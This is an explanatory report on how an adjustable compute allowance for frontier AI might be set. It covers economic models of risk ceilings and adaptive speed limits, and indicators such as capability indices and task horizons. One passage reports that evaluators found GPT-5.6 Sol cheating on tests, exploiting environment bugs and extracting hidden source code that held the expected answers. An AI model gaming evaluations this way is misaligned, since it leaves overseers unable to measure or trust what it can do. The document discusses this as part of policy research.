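A regulator who fully believes the test does better than the fixed allowance only if the test is right more than 75% of the time. A regulator who properly discounts the result for the test's unreliability never does worse than the fixed allowance, because they would leave the allowance at 30 if the test were useless.

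Newell and Pizer derive both results in general form. An indexed quota that responds to its index by the right amount is never worse than a fixed one. Its gain is the gain from perfect knowledge multiplied by the square of the correlation between the index and the unknown quantity. Here, a test that is 80% accurate has a correlation of 0.6. The square is 0.36, and proper discounting recovers 36 of the 100 lost under the fixed allowance. They also find that an indexed quota becomes worse than a fixed one once it moves by more than about twice the right amount. At 75% accuracy, the quota should move by 5 units, and fully believing the test would move it by 10, twice as much.

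Proper discounting is harder when developers interfere with the test. Suppose they hide half of the true alarms, while false alarms still get through. The average loss from fully believing the test doubles to 160. A regulator who knows exactly how much they hide would set the allowance at about 27 after an alarm and 31 otherwise, and would lose about 95, only slightly less than with the fixed allowance. A regulator who doesn't know about the hiding would keep using 24 and 36, and would lose 112. A discounted test is therefore guaranteed not to make things worse only if the regulator has a fair idea of how bad the test is.

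### The argument for adjustability

The case for an adjustable allowance rests on four premises:

1. The danger from a unit of compute is uncertain now, but people will learn more about it.
2. Some indicator tracks the danger.
3. The allowance can change soon enough to matter.
4. Whoever sets the allowance will change it as promised.

All four conditions have to hold. A regulator who learns of a danger but can't act for two years has a fixed quota in practice, and so does one who can act but gives in to the industry. The indicator can fail, for example, because alarms are hidden. Learning and timing raise different problems, which would remain even with a reliable test and a determined regulator.

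### Learning how dangerous compute is

An adjustable allowance helps only with uncertainty that later evidence reduces. A timetable can handle changes that drafters foresee, so adjustment is useful only for those they can't predict. Its value shrinks quickly as this uncertainty falls. If θ in the worked example were 30 or 50 instead of 20 or 60, the fixed allowance would lose 25 instead of 100. Halving the uncertainty therefore removes three quarters of the possible gain, and the rest would hardly justify writing a complicated rule.

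Uncertainty about AI is large. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Koh and Sanguanmoo also doubt that regulators can know in advance what companies will learn about a new technology, how fast they will learn it, or whether they can learn anything at all. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, but regulators would have to write their rules before finding out.

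Some harms give little warning before they happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous AI would have a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that AI is dangerous has dropped only to about 42%. In the worked example, this would justify raising the allowance from 30 units to about 31.6. Companies and politicians might easily treat those three years as much stronger evidence of safety than they are.

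Koh and Sanguanmoo show how this kind of optimism can lead to very bad results. In their model, a company privately learns about a technology as it develops it, and wants to take development further than society wants. Each stage that passes without bad news makes the company just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. Under many rules, including a constant tax per unit of development, society's possible loss has no limit. The rule with the best guaranteed result is a fixed fee plus a hard quota. The company pays nothing extra to continue below the quota, so it has every reason to respond to what it learns, but it has to stop at the quota however optimistic it is.

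That result supports a fixed quota only while the regulator learns nothing. Once the regulator learns, a quota that adjusts with its belief gives the best guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the fixed quota as an approximation for the short run, when companies learn and build faster than regulators can respond. In AI, the length of that short run depends on how much regulators can see of what happens inside the companies.

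A compute limit can also delay the evidence needed to set it well. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn some things about a technology only by expanding it, and others only as time passes, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. If the dangers of larger models become clear only when they are built, a tight allowance postpones the evidence that might justify relaxing it, but if researchers can find those dangers by studying existing models for longer, a tight allowance delays less of the evidence and gives them more time to gather it. AI probably involves both kinds of learning, and an allowance that limits capability research but leaves room for safety research would at least preserve the learning that comes with time.

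### Harm that nobody can reverse

The worked example treats allowing 10 units too many as no worse than allowing 10 too few. That is wrong if the harm from allowing too much compute is permanent, because the regulator may not get a chance to correct the mistake. If the regulator allows too little this year, it can allow more next year, and the main loss is a year's delay.

We can include this simply by counting excess compute more heavily. Suppose that when AI is dangerous, an allowance that is too high by *d* units causes a loss of 4*d*² instead of *d*², while the loss from allowing too little stays the same. The best fixed allowance drops from 30 to 24, with an average loss of 160. A regulator who fully believes a test that is 80% accurate now has an average loss of 200, so the fixed allowance is better. Fully believing the test is better only if it is right more than 84% of the time, up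 from 75%.

Proper discounting still beats the fixed allowance, with an average loss of about 118, but the two test results no longer have equal and opposite effects. After an alarm, the regulator should allow about 21 units, close to the 20 that would be right if AI were certainly dangerous, but without an alarm it should allow only 30, far from the 40 that would be right if AI were certainly safe. When allowing too much is much worse than allowing too little, reassuring evidence has to be stronger than alarming evidence to justify a change of the same size.

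Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse irreversibility more fully. In their model, a company chooses at each date how far to develop a technology and can never go back to a lower level. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if things go well or suffer less if they go badly. The regulator can tax the company's choices in any way that depends on what the regulator knows.

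The rule with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap, at each date, on the level of the technology that depends on the evidence so far. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If the company always goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator planned. If the company stays below it, society is at least as well off, because even a company keener than society to press on has found a reason for caution.

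This is the strongest theoretical argument for adjusting a limit on AI, but three features of the model narrow what it proves. The model assumes that the company can't corrupt the regulator's information, though that information may be incomplete. If the regulator learns nothing, the adaptive limit becomes a timetable set in advance, which is a fixed quota. And the limit never falls, because the technology can't go backward, so bad news can only stop the limit from rising. A compute allowance can fall, since it restricts what developers do each year and not what they have already achieved, but after a cut they would still know how to build the models they have.

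Waiting has a further benefit if people use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a dangerous technology that may become safe over time, but is less likely to do so at higher levels of development. An adaptive limit still gives the best guarantee, and the regulator has a second reason to start with a low limit.

### Moving the allowance in time

Delay reduces the value of an adjustable allowance in two ways, the simpler being that the old allowance stays in force while officials decide. In the original worked example, a regulator who discounts the 80% test properly gains 36 over a full year compared with the fixed allowance. If the new allowance takes effect only after six months, the gain that year is 18.

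The other effect is that the evidence goes out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the truth changes between the test and the new allowance, from fairly safe to dangerous or the reverse. A test that was right 80% of the time is then right only 74% of the time when the allowance takes effect (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Full belief is better than a fixed allowance only above 75%, so a rule can fail even though its test was accurate enough when it was run.

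AI may change too fast for yearly reviews. In Gan's model, moving from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work takes 18 months at full speed, and compute grows eightfold. A commission that met every January would meet once or twice in that time. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measured data, so the real period could be several years, which would make yearly reviews much more likely to keep up.

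Gan studies rules meant to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and points out that a pause can't undo a breach that happened before it began. Safety research also takes time. In the scenario, the final model without any protection carries about 57 times the permitted risk. Reducing that to the permitted level would take at least 17 months, even if the company put all its compute into safety research. A regulator could cut an allowance overnight when a test result arrives, but if it waited until the danger was plain, it would have to keep the allowance tight for a long time while the research was done.

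A trigger or formula written in advance removes most of the time needed to decide, but also the chance to check whether an alarm is false. Because allowing too much compute may be much worse than allowing too little, a sensible compromise would be to make cuts automatic and quick, and to allow increases only after a review. Developers might then lose a few months of research to a false alarm, but reviewers would have a chance to catch false reassurance before it led to harm.

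### Planning years ahead

Because data centres take years to build, changing the allowance imposes costs that the worked example leaves out. Suppose developers prepare for 30 units, and that moving the allowance *d* units away from this costs them *d*² in idle equipment or rushed purchases. With the 80% test, the regulator should then move the allowance by 3 units instead of 6, to 27 or 33. The average loss, including these costs, is 82, compared with 64 without them and 100 under the fixed allowance. Costs that grow with the size of the change are a reason for smaller changes, but they remove almost all the benefit of adjusting only when they are very high.

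Other costs arise as soon as the law lets the allowance change, even if it never does. Lenders may charge every developer more because nobody knows what next year's allowance will be. If that costs more than 36 in the example, the fixed quota is better. Nobody has a good estimate of this cost for AI companies, so opponents of adjustable allowances could be right about it but unable to prove it.

How much a company loses from a cut depends on what the allowance covers. If it limits all the chips a company may run, a cut leaves expensive equipment idle. If it limits only capability research, the company can use the same chips to serve customers, and loses only the difference in earnings between the two uses. That difference may be large for a company that expects its next model to dominate the market, but lenders can at least count on some revenue from the data center.

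In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2019) find that when companies can trade permits over time, today's price reflects what they expect the regulator to do later. A government that aims only at society's net benefit can therefore reach the best outcome in every period by updating the quantity well, which it can't do with a tax that stays fixed between updates. For compute, this favours a published formula over a commission with wide discretion, because developers can forecast a formula's updates by watching the indicator.

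The mechanism that Pizer and Prest rely on would be risky for AI, however, because developers could save permits and use them all in one very large training run. Weitzman, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), is also less favourable to permits that companies can save and borrow. In his model, where companies learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better. Companies save and borrow permits to suit their own costs, and need not consider new evidence about danger.

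Giving notice of every change would help companies plan, but it would also delay the response. Two years' notice would let a developer finish a data centre it had already started, but it would be longer than the entire 18 months of development in Gan's scenario. Notice makes more sense for increases, because a company needs time to buy chips before it can use a larger allowance. For cuts, the law could instead set a public minimum that the allowance would not go below except in an emergency. A developer promised at least 20 units could confidently finance equipment for 20 and treat anything above that as a risk.

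## What models of AI development say about fixed compute rules

The economic models so far mostly treat the danger from compute as something a regulator has to discover. But a limit on AI development can also change the danger, because developers may use the extra time to make their systems safer. How much safer depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this uncertainty and compares rules that fix how a developer uses its compute with a rule that limits risk directly.

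### One developer and three uses of compute

The model follows a single developer through the takeoff, the period from automated software engineering to AI better than top human experts. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The full-speed developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

Progress speeds itself up, because better models do research faster. If *F* is the capability of the best model, *K* is total compute and *x* is the share in capability research, capability grows at a speed of

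φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

The square root means that four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(*F*), which is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*, rises tenfold over the 18 months. Together with the growth in compute, this makes research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

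Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model safer. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, a month of it reduces all later danger by 8.3%. Giving it all the compute, 20 times as much, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because some learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already, is

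(*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed) × e^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the danger of running a model, which has more chances to act against its developer's intentions the longer it runs. The term *k* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month totals 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

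Gan's scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed and thinks a system of outside safety assessments would reduce it to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would also reduce it to 40%, and works out how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen. This "fitted" productivity therefore combines one group's judgment with one economist's interpretation of it. AI researchers in surveys that Gan cites are less pessimistic, with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

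The papers behind this section are also recent working papers, from 2026, so other economists have had little time to look for mistakes. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and then checked the output.

### Fixed dates or fixed risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed a risk ceiling among its options for pacing AI. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each frontier company creates, and no company could exceed a set level, such as 1% a month. Gan tests a looser ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% combined. In the model, full-speed development exceeds this ceiling after about 13 months.

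In the model, the speed of progress depends on research compute but not on safety knowledge. A rule that fixes compute shares therefore fixes the date of every milestone, whether or not safety research succeeds, so disappointing research increases risk. Under a risk ceiling, disappointing research increases delay instead, because the developer has to wait until it knows enough to continue.

Gan simulates two rules. The first is a set of compute floors like those Lifland and colleagues propose, which here leave 7.7% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety research. The second is a ceiling under which the developer slows down just enough to comply and moves the freed compute into safety research. Gan sets both rules so that they delay AI by at most 12 months if the productivity of safety research matches the fitted figure. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in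 every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Longest delay under floors | Chance of catastrophe under floors | Longest delay under ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling does surprisingly badly, partly because it limits monthly risk rather than total risk. At a hazard of 4.9% a month, the chance of catastrophe can reach 77% over 30 months, and more over a longer delay. This version of the ceiling also has no effect until the hazard reaches the limit, while the floors put five times the usual share into safety research from the first day. The table therefore compares early and late responses as much as it compares compute rules and risk rules.

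The table's results also depend on Gan's choice to keep the full-speed chance at 75% in every row, which means that the unprotected models are less dangerous in rows where safety research is weaker. If the models stay equally dangerous and safety research is half as productive, the full-speed chance rises to about 94%. The ceiling then reduces risk only to 88%, with a delay of almost 33 months. A government that could accept a delay of at most one year would have to break its promise in either case.

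Gan repeats the comparison for ten versions of how safety research might work, each time adjusting the rules so that each causes 12 months of delay. The floors reduce the chance of catastrophe in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. It reduces the chance more than the floors do in only two versions, by less than three points, and in those versions safety research becomes more productive as models improve or as compute grows.

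### Why slowing down can raise risk

The floors do well in these simulations because safety research provides at least some protection. If it provided none, a slower developer would just spend more months operating dangerous models.

Suppose a developer builds three models in turn. Operating them carries hazards of 1%, 2% and 4% a month, and advancing to each one adds a hazard of 5%. At full speed, each model stays in use for three months before the next replaces it. The hazards of operation add up to 0.21 and those of advancing to 0.15, for a total of 0.36, or a 30% chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the hazards of operation double to 0.42 and those of advancing stay at 0.15, for a total of 0.57, or a 43% chance. Slowing down is worthwhile in this example only if safety research done in the extra time cuts this total by more than 37%.

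In Gan's scenario, the compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by about five points, from 75% to 80%, if safety research achieves nothing. Making developers do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by about 17 points, because most of that rule's delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

A 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even when safety research achieves nothing. Operating the first model for an extra year adds little danger, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous stages faster. After about month 13, the model in use is already so dangerous that a pause raises risk.

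This result needs some caution because it treats a rapid catch-up as a benefit. Gan assumes that advancing twice as fast doubles the hazard per month, so the danger of each step stays the same. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, an early pause could also raise risk. The same worry applies to large stocks of unused chips when an agreement collapses.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

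A government may want to promise to limit both risk and delay, because a long delay could let a rival take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months beyond the 18 needed at full speed, for a total of 30.

The final model's hazard must be halved about 5.8 times to bring it down from 57 times the ceiling. If all compute goes to safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (the rounded figures give slightly less), well within the 30 available. If safety research is only half as productive, the work takes at least 34.4 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the fitted productivity.

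Even that is optimistic, because a developer that spent all 30 months on safety research would never build the final model. Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, which is feasible, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original 18-month path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and keep the other 87.5% in safety research.

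Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted figure. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 69% of the fitted productivity and 2% at the fitted productivity itself. At full speed, the chance is 75% at the fitted productivity and would be higher at 69% of it, so in that case the policy lowers the risk by more than 67 percentage points. Gan's results don't show whether any policy could meet both promises if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the fitted figure.

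Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss isn't larger, even though they get no service for the first 30 months, because compute and quality grow so quickly that most of the value comes late in the period. Gan doesn't model company finances, so the estimate doesn't show how a developer would survive those 30 months without revenue. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could use a milder version, with 7.5 months of learning followed by a mix of all three uses. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value of services over five years, and an 8% chance of catastrophe would remain.

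Learn-then-replay is a fixed timetable that gives capability research no compute for a year and 12.5% for the next 18 months, whatever anyone learns in the meantime. A fixed compute rule can therefore keep risk under a ceiling without anyone estimating the risk every month, provided its drafters were right about how unproductive safety research could be. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 65% for slowing down at the last moment, although both obey the same ceiling.

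The policy depends heavily on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of the safety knowledge loses its value over the takeoff, productivity has to be at least 107% of the fitted figure, so the policy fails even if the fitted figure is correct. Other inputs have less effect on whether the policy works. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the required productivity drops to 59% of the fitted figure, though the cost rises to 43% of five-year services. If the danger at full speed is 5% instead of 75%, the required productivity stays the same as long as the government lowers the ceiling in proportion, to about 0.2% a month for all companies together.

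### Committing before anyone knows

A fixed rule commits the regulator before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses nearly the same model to measure the resulting loss. The regulator must choose constant shares for the three uses of compute. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, and in the main case customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would get during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

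Gan considers 13 ways that safety research might work. They differ in several respects, including how productive the research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability. The regulator doesn't know which is true and uses minimax regret instead of assigning probabilities to them. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than the rule the regulator would have chosen with full knowledge, and the regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

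An invented example with three rules and two possibilities shows how this works.

| Safety share | Risk if safety research is weak | Risk if it is strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 50% | 6 points |
| 15% | 68% | 45% | 1 point |
| 20% | 70% | 44% | 2 points |

A fully informed regulator would choose 15% if safety research is weak and 20% if it is strong, giving risks of 68% and 44% respectively. An uninformed regulator should choose 15%, because the risk is then at most one percentage point higher than under the informed choice.

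In the ten of Gan's 13 cases where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the chosen rule is within 0.15 points of the informed choice, or within 0.28 points when Gan allows customers to lose more. This is the most favourable result for fixed rules in either paper. Constant shares cause the same customer losses and the same delay however well safety research works, so the regulator knows from the start which rules stay within the allowed limits. The ranking of those rules hardly changes from one case to another, so better information would rarely lead to a different choice.

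The informed regulator in this test also has to choose constant shares, so the test measures the value of knowing more at the start, not the value of adjusting later. Changing the shares over time can help much more. The best constant rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%, while a twelve-stage schedule with the same cost to customers reduces it to 51%. The schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and lowers that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. In the model, everyone knows when each stage will arrive, so the schedule could set the dates in advance. A real regulator doesn't know those dates and would have to measure capability to decide when to change the shares.

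A rule with little regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues after the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe under the main rule is 99%, and its regret is small only because every other feasible constant rule is about as bad.

The favourable result disappears when safety research also advances capability. The same shares then cause less delay and burden customers less, so an informed regulator could require more safety research. In the invented example, a 25% share might be feasible only in that case. A regulator who doesn't know whether it applies can't choose 25% without risking a broken promise to customers. In Gan's main case, the largest regret is 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety research advances capability would eliminate that regret, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. Lifland and colleagues expect most safety research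 to serve both purposes, so safety research that also advances capability may well be the normal case.

### Whether to cut capability research at all

Most proposed compute allowances limit capability research, but Gan's main fixed rule leaves its share of compute at 50%. The extra compute for safety research comes from customers, whose share falls from 45% to about 35%. Cutting capability research would give safety research more time, but it would also delay the better models and the large increase in compute that customers would get once development finished.

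The answer reverses if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because taking a little from such a large share causes less delay. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical developer is almost exactly at 64%. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's financial statements, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour cutting research, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. Capability research should also give up some compute if customers couldn't use the compute that would become free once development finished.

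Both cases assume that the regulator wants to limit how much service customers lose. The more service the public is willing to give up, the more of the extra safety compute should come from capability research, mostly early in the takeoff.

### Different assumptions behind adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a cap that responds to evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee. Their finding is compatible with the apparently opposite result of Gan's test of constant shares because the two concern different questions.

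In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator is unsure how dangerous the technology is and learns more over time. In Gan's test, the regulator is unsure how safety research works and learns nothing before the takeoff ends, so the test can't show that responding to new evidence is useless.

The two models also make different assumptions about the company. Gan's developer follows the rule exactly and has no aims of its own, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule has to work against a company that is trying to get the most out of it. Their "worst case" covers everything the company might know or want, but not a regulator that starts with the wrong belief about the danger, because the guarantee is an average based on that belief. A regulator far too confident that AI is safe would set the cap too high under their rule, as it would with a fixed quota.

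Koh and Sanguanmoo's second argument for adaptive limits is that the regulator has no reason to abandon them, because they already match what it would choose at each date. By contrast, suppose a government adopts learn-then-replay, and the early safety results look excellent after eight months without AI services. The government would be tempted to end the learning year early, and a company that expected this would prepare for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. Gan assumes that the regulator sticks to the shares.

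Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap applies to the level of the technology, so to turn it into a compute allowance, a regulator would have to keep estimating how much compute corresponds to the permitted level as training becomes more efficient. An error in that estimate would weaken the guarantee.

Neither model includes a rival that reacts to the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company, and Gan represents competition only by the 12-month deadline. Gan leaves races between laboratories to a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and agreements between countries to another. If a rival speeds up when the regulated developer slows down, 12 months may be too long. If the rival also slows down, a government could accept more delay, and a risk ceiling would become easier to keep.

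## Which indicators could move an allowance

Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit needs a signal about danger, and the compute floors that Lifland and colleagues propose need a capability score. A regulator would have to find these among measurements designed mostly for other purposes, such as comparing products or guiding research.

A good indicator rises as danger rises, and does so early enough for a change in the allowance to help. It is hard for developers, or the models themselves, to manipulate. A given value also means the same thing for every developer and in every year, because otherwise a law that specifies a number will treat similar models differently.

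### Capability indices

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A plain average wouldn't work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability *C*, gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

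1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models that share no benchmark as long as other models connect them. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 125.8 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. Its page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives 167. The index rose by 11% from GPT-5 to Astra, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A formula that divided the allowance by the index would cut it by only 10% for over a year of rapid progress. A sensible formula would use differences in score. For example, it could allow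 1,000 units at a score of 150 and halve the allowance for every 15 points above that, which gives about 456 units at Astra's score.

Because Epoch fits all the values together, adding a new model or benchmark can shift old scores. For example, o1's score rose from 142.3 to 142.7 in a later edition of the table. Under the halving formula, that shift changes the allowance by about 2%. But if a trigger at 142.5 cut the allowance from 1,000 units to 500, the same shift would halve it, although nobody had changed the model. A law could freeze one edition of the index, but the frozen benchmarks would soon become so easy that they no longer distinguished new models from one another.

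The growth rate of an index is even less certain than its level. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's own version of the index from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

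Suppose a regulator divides an allowance of 1,000 units by this acceleration. The main estimate gives 526 units, and the estimate for all developers gives 714. The full range runs from 345 to 909.

The result also depends on which models the regulator can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An index of public models would therefore lag behind what a company can do internally.

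An index picks up progress that compute figures miss. For example, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. But the index measures general ability, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and a model can get much better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues suggest focusing the index on risky skills, above all the ability to automate AI research.

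### Task horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A legislator can understand "a day's work" more easily than 167 points, but the measurement is no more reliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where its ability ends.

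In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats these attempts. The table applies two formulas to the three results. Both formulas allow 1,000 units at a horizon of 10 hours. Each time the horizon doubles, the steep formula halves the allowance and the gentle one subtracts 100 units from it.

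| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% confidence interval | Steep formula | Gentle formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 885 units | 982 units |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 141 units | 717 units |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 37 units or less | 525 units or less |

A scoring decision changes the allowance by a factor of 24 under the steep formula and about two under the gentle one. But the gentle formula also responds less to real progress.

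METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. But if an allowance depended on the horizon, this rule would reward a developer whose model cheats more, because a lower horizon would raise the allowance. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6.

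The horizon's meaning outside the test is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday research, which is messier than a benchmark. He also finds that, from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. If he is right, an allowance based on the benchmark would tighten faster than the danger of automated research warrants. The objection applies less to hacking, where success is often as clear as in a test.

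### Single benchmarks

A single benchmark is simpler than an index, but its result can depend on the harness, the software that passes the model its instructions and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

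If a regulator set the allowance at 10 units for each percentage point that the best model fails, the allowance would be 373 units with the standard harness and one unit with the other. ARC Prize uses the standard result to compare developers because every model gets the same help. But a company that wants to automate its research will use the best harness it has, so the higher score may be a better indicator of danger.

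Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When ARC Prize released the test in March, the best score was about 0.5%. A formula based on the test would have been useful for about six months.

### How much research AI does

The share of AI research done by AI is close to what worries many supporters of pacing, and it should rise before models can build their successors alone. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

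If the allowance fell in proportion to this share, it would have dropped from just over 990 units to 740 in six months. A company could reverse some of that cut without slowing its research by having staff approve more of the plans, so that fewer projects count as led by AI.

The share is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Research could be much faster than that if AI also helps with the work that people lead, or slower if people spend a lot of time correcting AI's mistakes.

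According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI instead reports the number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August. It also reports that more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help at least once. Neither measure can be converted into a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

A regulator could try to measure the speed-up directly, but the available methods give different results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Productivity at one's own tasks isn't the same as overall progress, but a regulator who divided 1,000 units by the first figure would allow about 83 units, while one who used the second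 would allow about 500.

There is good reason to distrust self-reports of how much AI speeds up work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up reported in February (METR, 2026), some of the same people took about 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and the true gain may be larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

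Output data also has problems. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding tools more than doubled what a researcher there could do. His calculation assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows what could happen when an indicator is close to its trigger. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just under two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in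 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the law had halved the company's allowance at a factor of two, half its research compute could have depended on whether 1.97 was rounded up.

### Perplexity

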